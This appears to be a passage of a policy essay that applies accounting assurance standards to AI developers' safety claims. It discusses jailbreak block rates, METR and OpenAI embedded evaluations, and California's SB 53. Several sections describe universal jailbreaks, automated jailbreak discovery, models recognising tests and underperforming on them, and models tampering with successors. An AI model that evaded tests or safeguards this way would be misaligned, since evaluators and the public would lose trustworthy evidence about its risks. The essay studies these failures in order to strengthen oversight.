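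Here too METR relied partly on later events, and would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6 in public use, although it shows only that nobody noticed a serious incident. A developer making a claim about its next model has no comparable evidence, because nobody outside the company has used that model yet.

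Reviewers have to rely on the developer for some information. METR ran its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, but it also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, which included whether training had given the model an incentive to hide its reasoning. If an answer had been wrong, METR's tests might not have revealed it. An assurer would also ask for documents, such as the training records.

METR's review of Anthropic's February report on automated research covers only the risk from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model" (METR, 2026). Limiting the conclusion by capability rather than by date suits AI well, because readers know that it lapses as soon as Anthropic starts using a more capable model. METR has therefore not endorsed any claim that safeguards will stay adequate through the next generation of models.

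The review of the August report came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If time horizons double every four months, Anthropic's best models could by then have had nearly twice the time horizon of those reviewed. The delay had a benefit, because METR had more access than before, including to extensive non-public data, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. But an investor would not want to wait until April for an opinion on a forecast for the year starting in January, and AI may be changing fast enough for a 16-week delay to matter as much.

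Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the trust that oversees the company requests one, or if Anthropic both concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and significantly redacts the report. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but not on whether its safeguards worked.

### What would support a stable block rate

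Suppose a developer estimates that there are 2,000 attempts a year to misuse its model to make weapons. Its safeguards block 99.5 percent of them, so 10 get through. The developer claims that the safeguards will stay adequate for the next year. If the block rate fell to 98 percent, a drop that might look like noise on a chart, 40 attempts would get through, four times as many as before.

An assurer would first ask how the developer measured 99.5 percent. Blocking all of 100 test attacks is not enough evidence, because safeguards that block 98 percent of attacks have about a 13 percent chance of doing so (0.98¹⁰⁰). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is at least 99.5 percent, the developer would need about 600 independent tests without a single failure. That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real attempts, but attackers do not choose their methods at random and will repeat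 one that works.

Block rates measured in real use can be too high because the developer counts only what it detects. If a developer records 2,000 attempts to bypass its safeguards, 10 of them successful, its measured block rate is 99.5 percent. If another 30 attempts succeeded unnoticed, the true rate is about 98 percent.

The assurer would then ask what could change the rate during the year.

| What happens | Attempts that get through | Block rate for the year |
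|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 10 | 99.5% |
| Twice as many people try | 20 | 99.5% |
| A jailbreak halves the block rate to about 50% for a week | 29 | 98.5% |
| The developer leaves 1.5% of attempts unscreened by mistake | 40 | 98.0% |
| A jailbreak halves the block rate to about 50% for a month | 93 | 95.4% |

Testing the classifier will not reveal the mistake in the fourth row, because the classifier works well wherever the developer has switched it on. Of the 2,000 attempts, 30 bypass it and about 10 of the rest succeed. Anthropic's gap in coverage went unnoticed for eleven months, even though the company tests its classifiers constantly. An assurer should therefore check where the safeguards are running before assessing how well they work.

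The rows about jailbreaks matter because failures come in clusters. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, others may copy it, and the block rate can collapse until the developer fixes the weakness. In this example, fixing it within a week instead of a month prevents 64 successes, more than six times as many as the safeguards let through in an ordinary year. Anthropic said in 2024 that its planned safeguards included rapidly retraining its classifiers against newly discovered jailbreaks. A stable block rate would thus result from constant repairs, and an assurer would learn more about next year from the developer's repair times than from its average block rate.

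According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours, but every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

But attackers may become faster too. Anthropic met its jailbreak goal by building an automated system and comparing it with the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to find weaknesses. Both worked on the same eight questions about biological weapons against each of three generations of classifiers, giving 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

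Anthropic can now find and repair weaknesses sooner, but others may eventually build similar tools. A block rate that held against people working for months may therefore not hold against software working for a weekend. Neither result is a block rate, so a developer could not use either to justify a figure of 99.5 percent.

Safeguards could become inadequate even if attackers' success rate stayed the same. Ten successes might be tolerable if the model gives an attacker little more than a textbook does, but one might be too many if the model could replace a scarce expert. The developer's claim therefore has to include an assumption about which models it will release during the year. This assumption is easier to check than most because the developer controls its own releases.

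The same example can illustrate the EU code's safety margin. If the developer had decided to accept up to 40 successes a year with its current model, a measured 10 would give it a fourfold margin. A coverage error of 1.5 percent would use up the whole margin, and a month-long jailbreak would use it up twice over. To keep a margin through both kinds of failure, the developer would need a better safeguard, a faster repair team or a less dangerous model.

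The assurer should object to the claim as it stands, since it has no number, no conditions and a period longer than the evidence supports. A version that an assurer could work with might read:

> Over the next six months we expect to block at least 97 percent of attempts to misuse our current model for weapons. We are assuming that we do not release a more capable model, that our classifiers cover every product, and that we repair any universal jailbreak within a week.

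At the same pace, there would be about 1,000 attempts in six months. In one bad week 24 would get through, for a six-month block rate of 97.6 percent, so the 97 percent claim would still hold after one such failure but not after two. The assurer can recalculate this, check the developer's release plans, inspect the coverage of its classifiers and look up how long past repairs took. The assurer cannot check how many universal jailbreaks people will find in the six months. The developer should publish how many it dealt with in each of the last few six-month periods, and if the usual number was three, the assurer should not accept the 97 percent claim.

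## What carries over from company reporting to AI, and what does not

An assurer could check a developer's claim about blocked attacks much as they would check the delivery company's emissions forecast, by recalculating the figures, looking for missing assumptions and asking what supports the stated ones. But the IAASB did not write ISAE 3400 or ISSA 5000 for AI, so applying them to AI is an analogy that is stronger on some points than on others.

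| | Delivery company | AI developer | Accounting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Standards from a recognised body | Mostly the developer's own framework | Needs changing |
| Control over the outcome | Controls its vans but not the grid | Controls training and releases but not attackers | Transfers |
| Evidence | Fuel records, contracts, budgets | Benchmarks, staff surveys, tests a model may recognise | Needs changing |
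| Cost of an error | Investors lose money | Possibly many deaths | Fails as it stands |
| Speed of change | Years | Weeks or months | Annual cycle fails |
| The assurer | A profession with ethics rules and regulators | A few organisations without common rules | Rules transfer, but few institutions exist to enforce them |

### Criteria and control

The EU's code of practice may count as criteria from a recognised body, as IFRS S2 does, but it leaves each developer to define its own capability tiers. A forecast of when a developer will reach the next tier therefore depends on a criterion the developer wrote, and the assurer has to judge that criterion first.

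In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts there is much to audit yet. She argues that developers do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, concedes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that the lack of technical standards for capability tests makes it difficult to compare assessors' results.

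Cotra's argument is convincing for claims about misalignment but weaker for narrow claims, such as a forecast about a 160-hour time horizon on named tasks or a statement that classifiers cover every product. For narrow claims, an assurer could use the developer's criteria but should publish an opinion on those criteria, so that readers learn whether a threshold reflects the danger or is just easy to measure.

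The tests of control carry over with little change. Neither a reporting company nor an AI developer controls everything its claim depends on, but an assurer can compare either one's claim with its budget. A developer that forecasts slow progress while tripling its spending on computing power needs to explain the discrepancy, as does a company that promises 3,000 electric vans but pays for only 1,200.

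A developer has more control over its models' capabilities than the delivery company has over its parcel numbers, because it can stop training. It could replace the forecast "we expect no model to reach this threshold before June" with the commitment "we will not train a model past this threshold before June". An assurer could check the commitment against training records, although the developer would still need tests good enough to show when to stop.

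### Evidence from a system that may recognise the test

ACCA and CA ANZ rank direct observation as the strongest kind of evidence. This ranking is less reliable for AI because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Volkswagen set a precedent when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, and investigators could find it, but an AI developer may not know whether its model has learned to do something similar.

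An assurer can respond by relying less on staged tests and more on records of what models did during training and in everyday use inside the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then, a model that staff were already using could have tampered with its successor. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Accountants have long tested such procedures, so their methods are useful here even though their ranking of evidence is not.

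### What a missed error costs

An investor who relies on a bad emissions forecast can lose money, but investing in many companies reduces this risk because some of the forecast errors cancel out. Diversifying investments would not protect anyone from a pandemic that someone started with an AI model's help.

This affects how much risk of a wrong conclusion an assurer can accept. Suppose four developers each publish four risk reports a year, and one report in ten contains a serious error. An assurer who misses one serious error in 20 would let one through about every 12 years. An assurer who mostly questions managers might miss half, and would then let through nearly one a year. Most of these errors would not lead to a catastrophe, but the second rate still seems far too high. Limited assurance is therefore hard to justify for the most dangerous claims.

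The definition of a material misstatement also has to change, because it depends on the intended users. If they are investors, an assurer might ignore a classifier that leaves 1.5 percent of traffic unscreened, since the gap hardly affects profits. The intended users of a developer's safety claims should include regulators and the public.

### How quickly a conclusion ages

A van fleet's emissions rarely halve or double in a year, so an annual check is enough. For AI, the most important assumption can change while the assurer is still working. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR studied internal test results, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models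 on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

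Even so, it matters for the developer that claimed to be at least 18 months from a dangerous threshold. If growth were tenfold a year, its three remaining doublings would take about 11 months. If its progress had since accelerated, as Anthropic's may have, they would take about 10 months at 1.1 times that pace, 5 months at twice the pace and less than 4 months at 2.9 times. METR did not measure acceleration in time horizons specifically, and another developer's pace may differ, but an assurer could not ignore a range this wide.

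### Proposals for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter way to deal with outdated conclusions than any in financial assurance. Auditors would attach explicit assumptions and conditions to each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if a key assumption no longer held. They would also combine periodic deep reviews with extra ones after events such as a new release or a serious incident.

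They also propose four AI Assurance Levels. Unlike limited and reasonable assurance, these differ mainly in how far auditors have to trust what the company gives them:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all developers of advanced models.
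- **Level 2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels suit AI better than the accountants' two, because a developer usually knows far more about its models than anyone outside. But even perfect access would not show what models will be able to do next year, so a level 4 auditor could be sure that a developer had hidden nothing and still not know whether its forecast was right. The paper's eight design principles do not include a test for forecasts.

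*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes something narrower, an outside review of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for questions such as who should do the review and how much of it to publish. The review would cover a forecast only if the framework called for one, as it should at developers that have signed the EU code. The reviewer could then check that the forecast exists, but checking whether its assumptions are reasonable is a separate task, which ISAE 3400 describes.

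The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment: those that confirm a developer's work, those that test its claims by other methods and those that add expertise it lacks. The first kind includes a "holistic review", in which the reviewer traces the argument from the test results to the safety conclusion, looking for unstated assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds. An assurer tests a forecast in a similar way. The forum's examples concern what models and safeguards can do now, but the same review could cover a claim that safeguards will still be adequate in six months.

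### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies began letting assessors work inside their offices in late 2026, on rather different terms. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require some redactions. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all its evidence, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that evidence and publish their conclusions.

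Readers then have to trust the evaluator. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Giving reviewers more access does not necessarily mean that the public learns more. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing. The team that studied acceleration saw much more material, which gave Anthropic much more to redact.

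Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on acceleration. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. An accountant's working papers are private too, but in the United States the PCAOB can inspect them. METR has no equivalent regulator, which is one reason why Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB.

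OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot that followed appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the description of what each will do.

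| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with access to selected models and records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
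| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction for anyone interested in the future, because a model now used only internally may be released as a product next year. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the non-profit Transluce will see at least one such model. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

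Under an unusual rule in Apollo's terms, it may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm information, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the pilot. Under ISSA 5000, management also gives written confirmations, but the assurer uses them as extra evidence and doesn't need them as permission to publish.

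Readers of Transluce's report should find out what Transluce could not access. Accountants could learn from this kind of disclosure, since an assurer who turns down a forecast under ISAE 3400 does not have to tell anyone.

None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check a forecast. Apollo, for example, will assess whether training gave models a reason to subvert their safeguards and whether they have tried to, which are questions about the past and present. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer because it concerns the current pace of progress, a significant assumption in any capability forecast.

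### Independence and competence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated a client's employees would normally have to step aside.

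The comparison is less favorable to accountants on funding. The delivery company pays its own assurer, while METR is funded by donations, though developers have given it free access to models. But Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps businesses adopt AI and so may have a commercial reason to avoid alarming them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

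Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accountants' rules could fill part of this gap quickly. Bans on owning shares in a client, disclosure of personal ties and waiting periods before moving between auditor and client would work the same way in AI, and OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Gyges's point about authority is harder to address with such rules. A listed company can replace its auditor, but the law requires it to have one.

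Competence may be the scarcest resource. Few organisations can assess the most advanced models. An accounting firm would struggle to judge whether a benchmark measures research ability, and a machine-learning researcher may never have tested whether a company's list of assumptions is complete. A joint team seems the obvious answer, and ISSA 5000 already allows assurers to use outside experts.

### California's rule on misleading statements

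A developer's statement about future risk can also break the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. It also bars those with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

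The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Automated AI research is not on the list, so a claim that no model will do such research for 18 months might fall outside the act, unless it also misled people about one of the listed dangers or how the developer manages them.

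The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Sincere belief alone is therefore not enough, as in the Santos case. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the Australian rule that a company automatically loses if it has no evidence of its grounds.

Only California's attorney general can enforce the ban, so a group like the one that sued Santos could not bring a case under the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation over five years. Bad publicity would therefore probably deter a large developer more than the fine.

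The exception gives developers a reason to hire an assurer, because an independent report completed before a statement would help show that the statement was reasonable. It also gives them a reason to prefer an undemanding assurer. Before giving the report much weight, a court should therefore ask what the assurer tested.

### A specimen conclusion

Suppose the developer accepts the assurer's objection to "at least 18 months" and publishes this forecast on 1 March 2027:

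> We expect that none of our models, released or unreleased, will reach a 50 percent time horizon of 160 hours on the named research tasks before 1 June 2027.

The best model's horizon is 20 hours, so it would have to double every month to prove the forecast wrong. That is faster than even the top of METR's range for Anthropic would imply. An assurer's conclusion, with the same two parts as under ISAE 3400, could read:

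> In our opinion, the developer properly calculated this forecast from its assumptions ...

Shortening the forecast from 18 months to three makes it easier to defend but less useful. If a safeguard takes six months to build and nobody can rule out the dangerous capability for more than three, the developer can't rely on a forecast to decide when to start and has to start now. An assurer who forces a developer to shorten its forecast may do more good by showing that the work can't wait than by approving the shorter forecast.

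### Whether the wording gives false comfort

"Nothing has come to our attention" sounds reassuring but is a weak statement. If it concerns a possible catastrophe, a reader who mistakes it for confirmation of safety could make a terrible decision.

How much comfort assurance should give depends on what share of bad forecasts the assurer would catch. Suppose one forecast in ten rests on a seriously wrong assumption, and the assurer never objects to a sound forecast.

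| Share of bad forecasts the assurer catches | Chance that a forecast with a clean report is bad |
|---|---|
| No check | 10% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 2% |

An assurer who catches one bad forecast in ten gives readers almost no information, yet could word its conclusion the same way as one who catches eight in ten. Assurance can even leave the public worse off than no assurance would, for example if a regulator sees a clean report from an assurer who catches half of the bad forecasts and therefore cancels its own tests, which would have caught 80 percent.

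The specimen has three defences against this. The most dependable is the expiry date, because the conclusion lapses on 1 June whatever the models do. That limits how long a wrong conclusion can circulate, but three months may be long enough for serious harm.

The 40-hour trigger reacts faster but depends on the developer's tests. If a model recognises a test and does worse than it could, its measured horizon may stay below 40 hours, and the conclusion will stand when it should have lapsed. The developer could also be slow to test a new model. An assurer can spot delays from the test dates but has no equally simple way to tell whether a model held back.

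Published comparisons with outcomes help readers most with capability forecasts, because knowing how many of the last eight forecasts were right gives a rough error rate. They help little with claims that a catastrophe is unlikely. A developer might make that claim every quarter for five years without a catastrophe occurring. If the chance was the same each quarter, a reader could then be 95 percent confident only that it was below about 14 percent a quarter.

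The objection therefore succeeds against negative assurance on the most important claim, that a developer's models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An assurer should refuse to give such a conclusion. ISSA 5000 already provides grounds for refusing, because a limited assurance engagement must offer a meaningful level of assurance and must not mislead readers. A review like METR's suits such claims better. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, disagreed about whether those models might have crossed a warning threshold, and gave reasons that readers could weigh.
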